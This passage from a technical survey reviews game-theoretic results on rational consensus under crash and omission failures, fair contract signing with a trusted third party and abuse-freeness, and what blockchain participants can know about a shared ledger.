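Halpern and Vilaça rule this out with a condition on the prior called supporting reachability. A correct process is reachable from Carol without Ann if a chain of processes, one for each remaining round, starts with Carol, avoids Ann, and carries information from Carol to that process. The condition requires that, whatever Ann has seen, the probability that the news she might suppress fails to reach a correct process without her is at most 1/(2M), where M is the number of processes, including Ann, that she does not know to have crashed. Here M is 4, so she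 can give the first row a probability of at most 1/8.

The proof shows where the number 1/(2M) comes from. If a of the M processes share Ann's preference, following the protocol gives her a chance of a/M. Pretending to crash can make an earlier round seem clean in two ways. Either she alone missed a message, or a hidden path of crashes ends with her, so that only she has heard of an older crash. Each way has a probability of at most 1/(2M), which makes 1/M in total, and at best it makes her value certain to win. Otherwise she loses her own place in the draw, and her chance falls to (a − 1)/(M − 1). Altogether she gets at most

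1/M + (M − 1)/M × (a − 1)/(M − 1) = a/M,

which is what she had before. The condition is just strong enough for the proof.

Suppose every crash happens part-way through a round, the crashing process reaches each of the others with probability 1/2, and a second crash is very unlikely. With six processes, if Ann misses a message from Bob, the probability that all the others got it is 1/16, which is below the limit of 1/10. With four processes the probability is 1/4, which is above the limit of 1/6, so the condition fails. The condition must hold in every local state, so it can also fail late in a run of a larger system, when few processes are left. It is much easier to satisfy if most crashes happen between rounds, because then no other process receives the crashed process's messages.

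The prior must also be uniform, meaning that swapping the identities of the processes in a crash pattern does not change its probability. Halpern and Vilaça use this to show that the expected chance of Ann's preferred value being chosen always equals the share of processes with her preference among those she does not know to have crashed. The assumption suits a set of identical computers and allows crashes to be correlated. It fails if everyone knows that one machine is less reliable than the rest.

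Under these two conditions, and with f + 1 < n, the repaired protocol is a Nash equilibrium. The proof removes nine kinds of deviation from a strategy, one at a time, and shows that no removal leaves the process worse off.

The result covers a single deviator. Halpern and Vilaça say that a small variant also works for coalitions, but the reachability condition is then stronger. Suppose eight out of ten processes collude and one process can crash. News from a crashing outsider must reach the only other outsider without the coalition's help, with probability at least 19/20.

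### An empty threat to disagree

A process that detects a lie decides ⊥ and so gives itself the worst payoff, β₂. If it thought the others might not have noticed the lie, it would rather keep quiet and let them reach a decision.

Halpern and Vilaça make the threat credible through beliefs, as sequential equilibrium allows. In their sequence of mistakes, a process that deviates by accident almost always decides ⊥ at the same moment. A process that sees a deviation therefore believes that consensus has already failed and that it loses nothing by deciding ⊥ too. They also have to specify what a process does after its own deviation. If no other process can have noticed, it continues in whatever way is most likely to hide the deviation. With these changes, the protocol is a sequential equilibrium under the same conditions as before.

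The beliefs are consistent in the technical sense, but they are a poor match for the motive for cheating. A process that lies to win the draw would not decide ⊥ at the same time. Another process that suspected this motive would have a reason not to carry out the punishment, and the equilibrium does not protect against this.

### Deviations that must never break consensus

Bei and colleagues avoid priors by restricting which deviations a process considers. In their model, a violation of consensus has a payoff of −∞, so a process deviates only in ways that preserve consensus in every possible crash pattern. It takes any such deviation that benefits it in at least one pattern.

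This excludes the lie that defeated every protocol in the ex post setting. Bob cannot safely pretend he missed Ann's message, because Ann may still be running, in which case the others would catch him and refuse to agree. Ann also cannot safely pretend to crash if f others might really crash and the protocol punishes too many crashes. In the earlier calculation, β₂ = −∞ means that no ratio of p to q is high enough.

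Under this restriction, Bei and colleagues obtain stronger protection than Halpern and Vilaça do. Their deterministic protocol withstands any two colluding processes and their randomised one withstands n − 1, and both tolerate up to n − 1 crashes. However, if the colluders can talk to each other in an extra round after each ordinary round, no protocol withstands two colluders and a single crash.

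In their deterministic protocol, each process tracks what it can ever learn by labelling every message as sent, not sent, uncertain or never known. "Never known" means that the process will never learn whether the message was sent, because every message chain that could have told it has been broken. If one running process gives a message this label, no running process can ever learn whether it was sent. The processes use the labels to decide when the dictatorship should pass from a crashed process to the next.

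Halpern and Vilaça call the demand that consensus survive every deviation "unreasonably strong". A process might well accept a tiny risk of ⊥ for a likely gain, and their model lets it do so. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction also has a strange side effect. A protocol that resists manipulation with up to f crashes may not resist it with fewer, because a cautious process then has fewer crash patterns to worry about and can cheat more safely.

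### Resisting coalitions and faults together

A different standard, (k, t)-robustness, requires that no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, whatever up to t other players do. Abraham and colleagues' work on replacing mediators also requires that those other players be unable to lower anyone else's payoff.

For consensus, the second part is too strong a requirement. Bei and colleagues observe that even a trusted mediator could not provide it. The mediator would have to adopt some process's preferred value, and if that process were faulty, it could name a value that the others dislike.

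The first part fails as soon as sending messages lowers a player's payoff. Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *A Theory of BAR Games*, consider tasks that can succeed even if any one player has crashed but that need at least one message. Suppose the protocol requires Ann to send Bob a message. If Bob has crashed, she can get the same result and a higher payoff by not sending it. A (k, t)-robust protocol with k, t ≥ 1 must be optimal for her in that case too, so none exists for these tasks.

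A protocol can fail when processes try to save on messages. Clement and colleagues study a well-known broadcast protocol in which each process signs a new value and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it. A process can send fewer messages by forwarding the value to just enough others to be sure that a correct one receives it. The broadcast still works if only one process does this, but if they all do, faulty processes can make it fail every time. The original protocol is (k, t)-robust if sending messages doesn't lower a process's utility. Halpern and Vilaça's result also depends on this assumption, because their processes send messages to everyone in every round.

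Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*, replace the t arbitrary players with ones that can only crash. Their selfish players want disagreement, because a coalition that makes two groups accept different payments can spend the same money twice. Messages arrive within a time limit that the players don't know. They prove that no protocol can then withstand k selfish players and t crashes if k + 2t ≥ n, unless it rewards members of a coalition for betraying it. Standard protocols for this setting tolerate any number of crashes below n/2. When n is odd, a protocol that tolerates the maximum number of crashes cannot withstand even one selfish player without such rewards. This is the case, for example, with five processes and two possible crashes.

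Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli call the reward a baiting strategy. *TRAP* (2021) proves that it is similarly needed when the faulty players can act arbitrarily, and works out a reward and a deposit that make betrayal worthwhile. These results have little bearing on Halpern and Vilaça's processes, which get less utility from disagreement than from agreement, but they show how much the assumption β₁ > β₂ contributes.

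### Omitted messages and sparse communication

A process may also keep running but fail to send or receive some of its messages. If Bob hears nothing from Ann, he then cannot tell whether she crashed, she failed to send her message, or he failed to receive it.

Zhang, Shen and Zhao (2022), in *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures*, deal with this by tracking links instead of processes. Once Bob misses a message from Ann, he stops sending to her and ignores anything she sends, so the link between them is permanently dead. If Ann has dead links to more than t others, she knows she is faulty, because at most t processes are faulty and so at least one of those links leads to a correct process. She then withdraws without deciding.

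The rest resembles Halpern and Vilaça's protocol, with random numbers as proof of receipt and a draw among the survivors. The processes also share their preferences as secrets, so no process knows the others' preferences early on. Zhang and colleagues prove that the protocol is a Nash equilibrium if n > 2t + 1 and the failures and preferences are suitably random. It takes t + 4 rounds, so a system of six processes can tolerate two faulty ones in six rounds.

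In these protocols, every process sends messages to every other, which takes at least on the order of n² messages. Clementi, Gualà and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model*, let each process contact only one other per round. Each process chooses a few random numbers as votes and a recipient for each. It reveals this plan to any process that asks, and then casts the votes. The process that received the votes with the smallest sum, modulo a large number, wins, and the others check those votes against the plans they collected earlier.

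With high probability, this protocol reaches a fair decision in a number of rounds proportional to log n. It withstands coalitions that are small compared with n/log n. But its faulty processes are silent from the start, so an adversary cannot make one crash at a critical moment. The lie about Ann's last message depends on such a crash.

### Learning everyone's input

A process gains an advantage if it learns the others' inputs before committing to its own. In *Distributed Computing Building Blocks for Rational Agents*, Afek, Ginzberg and colleagues define a task called knowledge sharing, in which every process must learn all the inputs, but none may learn the last missing input while it can still change its own. If every process can send messages to every other in synchronous rounds, one round is enough, since all of them send before any of them receives. A process that does not receive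 an expected message outputs ⊥. In an asynchronous ring, the processes pass the inputs around one at a time, starting from the process with the lowest name.

The rule that turns the inputs into a decision also matters. Afek and colleagues require every output to be equally likely for a process that lacks even one input. Deciding on the largest value violates this, because a process that wants 1 can claim to have 1. For consensus with an odd number of processes, they propose deciding 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. A process that does not know the others' inputs then cannot tell how a lie would change the result.

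The rule is not fair, because if one process out of five starts with 1 and the other four with 0, the decision is always 1. Halpern and Vilaça note that it also stops being an equilibrium once a process knows the other inputs. If one of the four with 0 knew them, it could claim a 1, which would make the number of 1s even and the decision 0, as it prefers.

Crashes are a further obstacle. When a silent process may really have crashed, Afek and colleagues cannot punish silence with ⊥, so they restart the protocol without that process. This is safe only if the processes draw new random inputs for each restart, since a process that fell silent would otherwise keep what it had already learnt. Their method therefore works for electing a leader but not for consensus, where the inputs are fixed. It also assumes that processes want to know the result. *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents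 using Games* (2025), as its title indicates, takes up another standard task, choosing a maximal set of processes that contains no two neighbours.

### Knowing how many there are

Knowledge sharing also requires some prior knowledge of how many processes take part. If the size of the network is unknown, a process can pose as several. Afek, Mansour and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* that no protocol for knowledge sharing is an equilibrium in every network if the processes can't put an upper limit on its size.

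Their proof joins two networks, D and E, through two connecting processes. Suppose the output becomes distributed knowledge in E no later than in D. A single process attached to D can then simulate E and the two connecting processes. It works out the result before D can, and if it dislikes the result, it can still change what it sends. To the members of D, everything looks as it would in the larger network, and they know nothing that rules that network out.

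An upper limit on the ring's size helps processes detect a cheater who poses as too many. Afek and colleagues give a protocol in which a cheater gains nothing unless it poses as more processes than the ring really has. Suppose everyone knows that the ring has between 10 and 19 members. In a ring of 10, a cheater would have to pose as at least 11, which together with the 9 others makes at least 20, so the others would detect it. In general, the protocol is safe if the largest possible size is less than twice the smallest.

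If the limit is 20 and all ring sizes from 10 to 20 are equally likely, posing as 11 processes succeeds only in a ring of 10, which has probability 1/11. In larger rings, the other processes detect the cheating and the protocol fails. An honest process gets its preferred result with probability 1/k if there are k equally likely results, so cheating improves its chances only if k is more than 11. With two possible results, cheating never helps in this protocol when all sizes in the range are equally likely, however wide the range.

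## Contract signing and public ledgers: what a party can know or prove

Two parties who sign a contract over a network have already agreed on the text, unlike the processes in the consensus games, which want a common decision but disagree about which one. Each party fears that the other will obtain a signature without giving one. If Ann sends Bob her signature first, he can keep it and send nothing back. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) starts from a known result that no deterministic protocol between two parties alone can prevent this.

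A trusted third party can solve the problem by collecting both signatures and then passing them on. But it has to handle every contract, which may cause delays, cost money and raise privacy concerns. In an optimistic protocol, the parties turn to the third party only if something goes wrong.

### Promises, aborts and resolutions

Several optimistic protocols follow the same pattern, which Chadha and colleagues describe in the journal version of their paper:

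1. Ann sends Bob a promise to sign.
2. Bob sends Ann a promise to sign.
3. Ann sends Bob her signature.
4. Bob sends Ann his signature.

The recipient of a promise can check that it is genuine but cannot turn it into a signature, although the third party can. If Bob's promise does not arrive, Ann can ask the third party to abort. A party who holds the other's promise but not the signature can ask the third party to resolve, that is, to turn the promises into signatures. The first request to arrive determines the outcome, and later requests get the same answer.

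Chadha and colleagues give the example of a stockbroker, Ann, who promises to sell Bob shares at a certain price. Bob promises to buy them, so he can no longer spend the money on anything else. He could go to the third party at once, but that may be slow or expensive, so he waits for Ann's signature. Meanwhile, she looks for a customer who will sell her the shares at the same price or less. If she finds one, she completes the deal with Bob. Otherwise, she tells the third party that Bob never answered and asks it to abort. The third party cannot detect the lie, because it has seen the same thing as in a run where Bob's promise got lost.

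This works better the longer Bob waits. If a suitable seller turns up in each minute with probability 0.1, Ann finds one with probability 0.41 if Bob waits five minutes and 0.65 if he waits ten.

### Advantage

Chadha and colleagues describe a protocol by its possible traces. A trace is a sequence of global states, each reached from the previous one by a single step, such as a move by one party or the expiry of a timer. The continuation tree at a state contains every trace that can start there, so it is the game tree from that state onward. The tree is finite because each party passes through a fixed series of stages and cannot go back.

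A strategy is a pruned version of this tree. Ann cuts off her own unwanted moves and everything that follows them. She has a strategy for reaching an outcome if she can prune the tree so that the outcome holds at every remaining leaf. If the strategy only has to work when Bob goes silent, she starts from a smaller tree that contains none of his moves.

A protocol is a function of local states, but a pruned tree can prescribe different moves at two nodes that Ann cannot tell apart. Kähler, Küsters and Wilke (2006), in *A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols*, rule this out by letting a strategy depend only on what the party has seen. Ann's two strategies in the stockbroker example meet this requirement.

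At each state, Ann has one of four levels of control over whether she gets Bob's signature:

- Level 2: she has a strategy that gets it whatever Bob does.
- Level 1: she can reach level 2 if Bob goes silent.
- Level 1/2: if Bob goes silent, she might get it but cannot make sure, for example because two messages are racing to the third party.
- Level 0: she cannot get it unless Bob makes another move.

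Bob has a level of control over Ann's signature in the same way. Chadha and colleagues assume that both parties start at level 0, and they define four properties:

- A protocol is fair if, whenever one party has obtained an honest party's signature, the honest party and the third party together have a strategy that gives the honest party the other signature.
- It is optimistic if two honest parties can finish without the third party as long as no timer expires, and an honest party contacts the third party only after a timer has expired.
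- It is timely if, at every state of such an undisturbed run, each party can bring the matter to an end when the other goes silent. The party must be able to reach a state where it is at level 2 or the other is at level 0.
- Ann has an advantage at a state if she has one strategy that brings Bob to level 0 and another that brings her to level 2. In other words, she can force either an abort or a completed contract.

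Chadha and colleagues prove that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a party who waits for the other gives the other an advantage at some point. Waiting is hard to express in a model without clocks, so they let Ann decide when Bob's timers expire. Nobody has this power in reality, but the assumption picks out the runs in which Bob waits as long as Ann needs him to.

The proof finds the moment at which Ann gains the advantage:

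1. In an undisturbed run, Ann starts at level 0 and ends at level 2. Consider the first move that raises her above level 0. Bob must have made it, because otherwise she could already have obtained his signature without him.
2. Just before that move, the protocol's timeliness gives Ann a way to end the matter if Bob goes silent. She is at level 0, so she cannot end it by getting his signature. She must therefore be able to bring Bob to level 0, which is an abort strategy.
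3. Bob's move sends nothing to the third party, since none of his timers has expired. Ann can ignore any message he sends her, so her abort strategy still works after the move.
4. The strategy was only meant for a silent Bob. But a Bob who waits does not contact the third party either, so it works against him too.
5. Ann can also carry on with the undisturbed run, which ends with her holding Bob's signature. She therefore has both strategies.

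The third step depends on reordering moves that do not affect each other, much as the proof of the knowledge-gain theorem deletes events outside a player's causal past. In the four-message protocol, the critical move is Bob's promise, or Ann's if she waits. In that case, Bob can then either go to the third party or do nothing. So whichever party waits is at a disadvantage.

The theorem requires timeliness. Chadha and colleagues discuss a three-message protocol, derived from one by Colin Boyd and Ernest Foo, in which only Bob can go to the third party. If he does not answer Ann's promise, she can only wait. He then has an advantage over her even if she does not want to wait, while she never has an advantage over him.

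A party who refuses to wait may still be at a disadvantage, depending on how the model treats time. If moves happen one after another, Bob cannot be sure that his request to resolve will arrive before Ann's request to abort. Kähler and colleagues let both requests arrive in the same round, so the third party needs a rule for ties. If it gives priority to resolving, Bob has an advantage as soon as Ann has sent her promise, even if she tries to abort immediately. If it gives priority to aborting, Ann has an advantage as soon as Bob has sent his promise. If it chooses at random, each side's strategy still succeeds with probability 1/2.

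### What an outsider can know

A protocol of this kind cannot stop Ann from having an advantage while Bob waits, but it may stop her from proving it to others. For instance, an auctioneer with proof of one buyer's bid could show it to another buyer. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie (*Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, 1999) call a protocol abuse-free if no party can ever prove to an outsider that it can choose between completing and cancelling the contract.

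Chadha and colleagues use the logic of knowledge to define what it means to prove something. A party's view of a state consists of its own internal state, its timers and the messages on its channels. Its observation of a trace is the sequence of its views and its own moves. Other parties' moves appear only as gaps, each containing an unknown number of moves. The observation is the party's own history, without a clock, as in the asynchronous systems of Fagin and colleagues.

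A party knows φ at the end of a trace if φ is true at the end of every trace whose observation it cannot computationally distinguish from the actual one. The earlier definition counted only traces that leave the party in the same local state, so an outsider with an encrypted message and the public key knew the plaintext. Under the new definition, a party considers more traces possible and so knows less. The outsider does not know the plaintext if no feasible computation can tell the message from an encryption of something else.

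Suppose Ann shows evidence to an outsider, Carol, who has none of the private keys and sees only what Ann gives her. Ann has a provable advantage over Bob if two conditions hold:

- Ann has an advantage over Bob.
- Ann can give Carol information from the run so far that causes Carol to know that Bob is taking part.

Carol does not need to know that Ann has the advantage, and the exchange with Bob may already be over. Chadha and colleagues chose this weak definition because the easier it is to have a provable advantage, the more protection an abuse-free protocol gives. Their theorem implies that every fair, optimistic, timely and abuse-free protocol has a run in which Ann has an advantage over a waiting Bob while Carol considers it possible that Bob is not taking part.

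Garay and colleagues achieve this with a promise that they call a private contract signature. Bob's promise to Ann contains an encrypted number and a proof that one of two statements is true:

- The number is 1, encrypted for the third party, and whoever made this promise can sign as Bob.
- The number is 2, encrypted for the third party, and whoever made this promise can sign as Ann.

Bob makes the first statement true. Ann knows she did not make the promise herself, so she knows it came from Bob. Carol sees the same promise but cannot tell whether the number is 1 or 2. Since Ann could have made a promise with a 2 on her own, Carol doesn't know that Bob is involved. The third party can decrypt the number, so it knows who made the promise and can convert it.

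This works only if Carol thinks that Ann could have faked the promise. Garay and colleagues describe an attack in which Ann and Carol share Ann's private key from the start, so that neither can use it alone. Carol would then know that Ann had not made the promise by herself. To prevent this, they assume that everyone who registers a public key must prove, in isolation, that they know the private key. Carol may also learn more by watching an exchange than by seeing a copy afterwards. In another protocol by N. Asokan, Victor Shoup and Michael Waidner, the recipient checks the promise in a live exchange of questions and answers, and Chadha and colleagues say that an outsider who is online and can observe it may be convinced.

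Kähler and colleagues define more directly what Carol should be convinced of. Carol applies a test to the message that Ann shows her. The test is convincing if Ann could pass it at some state where she can force either outcome, and if every state where she could pass it is such a state or comes after one. The definition has to allow for later states because Ann can keep her evidence and show it at any time, so Carol can learn only that Ann can force either outcome or once could.

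By this definition, an earlier protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner is open to abuse because its promises are ordinary signatures that anyone can check. The protocol of Garay and colleagues is abuse-free, although it gives one party an advantage.

### Parties who cheat only if it costs them nothing

The definition of an advantage covers what Ann could force but includes no payoffs. It therefore does not determine whether she would want to use either strategy, or whether a protocol that gives her an advantage is an equilibrium.

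*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) also takes the parties' motives into account. It specifies when each party is wronged, for example when the other has its signature but has given it nothing in return. An attack is a deviation by an alliance that wrongs somebody outside the alliance but none of its members. A protocol is safe if there is no attack on it.

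To turn this into a game, they give a party a payoff of 0 if it is wronged and 1 otherwise. They prove that a protocol is safe if and only if every way of following it is a strong secure equilibrium in which everyone gets 1. In such an equilibrium, no coalition can lower an outsider's payoff without lowering a member's payoff. A Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations that benefit the deviator, so it allows a player to harm others if her own payoff stays the same.

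The main example from Brice and colleagues has no trusted third party. Ann, Bob and Carol exchange items indefinitely, and anyone who sees cheating stops dealing with those responsible. Carol could help Ann cheat Bob, so the protocol is not fair in the usual sense. But Bob would then stop dealing with Carol, and she would be worse off without having cheated anybody herself. If Carol is rational, she refuses, and Brice and colleagues regard the protocol as reasonably safe.

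A protocol can be safe in this sense and still give one party an advantage. When the stockbroker aborts, neither party has the other's signature, so Bob is not wronged under the example condition above. If the modeller also counted Bob as wronged when his money is tied up for nothing, Ann's trick would be an attack, because it would wrong him but not her.

The games of Brice and colleagues also have no information sets, since every player sees every move. They argue that an attacker might make the right choice by luck, so a safe protocol has to withstand attackers who know everything. This reasoning applies to checking a given protocol. When the task is to find a protocol, the honest parties also have to act on what they know, and Brice and colleagues suggest that imperfect information might be useful there.

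### What a blockchain lets its users know

A public ledger could do some of the third party's work, because both parties can see its contents. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, Halpern and Pass (2017) ask what participants know when they keep such a ledger with a blockchain protocol, as Bitcoin's users do.

When people sign a contract in the same room, it becomes common knowledge that the contract is in force. A shared clock and a known limit on message delays can have the same effect. A blockchain has no shared clock, its participants come and go, and nobody knows which of them are honest (have followed the protocol since joining).

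Each participant has its own copy of the ledger, which is a sequence of transactions. The last few entries may still change, so Halpern and Pass consider a copy without its last T transactions or more, which they call a T-prefix. Two properties matter:

- T-consistency: if X is a T-prefix of an honest participant's ledger, then from that time on every honest participant's ledger begins with X.
- Δ-weak growth: if an honest participant's ledger has N transactions, then Δ time units later, and at all times after that, every honest participant's ledger has at least N.

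Consistency alone does not ensure that a contract settled in one party's ledger will become settled in the other's. Suppose T = 3, and Ann's ledger has ten transactions, with a contract in seventh place. Her first seven transactions are settled, so Bob's ledger must also contain the contract. But if his ledger has only eight transactions, only the first five are settled. As long as his ledger does not grow, he cannot be sure that the contract will stay or that Ann has it. Weak growth guarantees that his ledger will have at least ten transactions within Δ, and the contract will then be settled there too.

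Halpern and Pass define knowledge for a group whose membership changes. A participant may not know whether it is honest, because a fault may have made it depart from the protocol. Halpern and Pass therefore use the statement "I know that if I am honest, φ is true", and write E_H φ when this holds for every participant who is currently honest.

A fact φ is Δ-□-common knowledge if E_H φ (everyone honest knows φ) holds from Δ time units later onwards, everyone honest knows this from Δ time units later onwards, and so on without end. The symbol □ means "from now on" and covers honest participants who join later, whom ordinary Δ-common knowledge leaves out.

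The fact itself also depends on who is considering it, since a contract can be on Ann's ledger before it is on Bob's. Halpern and Pass use the fact "X is a T-prefix of my ledger", which refers to a different ledger for each participant. They prove that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- Whenever X is a T-prefix of an honest participant's ledger, it is a T-prefix of every honest participant's ledger from Δ time units later onwards.
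- Whenever X is a T-prefix of an honest participant's ledger, this fact is Δ-□-common knowledge among the honest participants.

Consistency and weak growth together imply the first condition, and therefore the second. The proof uses an induction rule like the one in *Common Knowledge, Regained*.

No known blockchain protocol guarantees these properties in every run. Bitcoin's protocol provides them with high probability if most participants are honest and its parameters suit network delays. Halpern and Pass require that, for each fixed adversary strategy, the run is good with probability at least 1 − ε. In the corresponding knowledge statement, each participant knows that if it is honest and the run is good, φ is true.

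This probability is assigned to the whole run at the start, whereas common q-belief concerns the probabilities that players assign during the run. If an honest participant receives information showing that the run has gone wrong, the statement is still true of that participant, but only because its condition fails, and it gives them no assurance about φ.

### Contracts that depend on the ledger

Halpern and Pass then test whether this kind of knowledge is enough for signing contracts. In their game, two players want to sign a contract once some event appears on the ledger, such as the registration of a house sale. A judge also has a copy of the ledger. If both players sign within a time limit of at least 2Δ after the event first appears in the settled part of the judge's ledger, each gets a high payoff. A player who signs alone, or signs without the event appearing in time, gets −∞. A player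 who does not sign gets 0.

It is a Nash equilibrium for each player to sign as soon as the event appears in the settled part of their own ledger. The other player will see it within Δ, and the judge saw it at most Δ earlier, so both sign within the limit. Δ-common knowledge is enough here. A high payoff is guaranteed only if the ledger provides it, assuming that signing does not affect what the players know about the event and that they think the event may never happen.

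In this game, the players sign outside the ledger. If they have to sign on it, consistency and growth are not enough, because neither property ensures that a player can add anything. Halpern and Pass describe what each kind of contract needs:

| How the players sign | What the protocol must provide |
|---|---|
| outside the ledger, within a time limit | consistency and weak growth |
| by adding signed copies to the ledger, within a time limit | also liveness: what an honest player wants to add appears within a known time |
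| by adding signed copies to the ledger, within a certain number of blocks (groups of transactions) | also a limit on how fast the ledger grows, so that other transactions cannot crowd out the signatures |

In the third case, whether the contract counts as signed is a fact about the ledger. By the same theorem, this fact becomes Δ-common knowledge whatever strategies the players use to sign, and they no longer need a judge. If participants who join later must also accept that the contract is signed, the players need the stronger version with □.

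Halpern and Pass add that these examples extend to protocols that work only with high probability, but the payoffs then need care. If the payoff for signing alone is −∞, any positive chance of failure makes signing worse than waiting. If the penalty is finite, signing is a bet, like Ann's on whether Bob has her message, and is worthwhile when the probability of failure is low enough.
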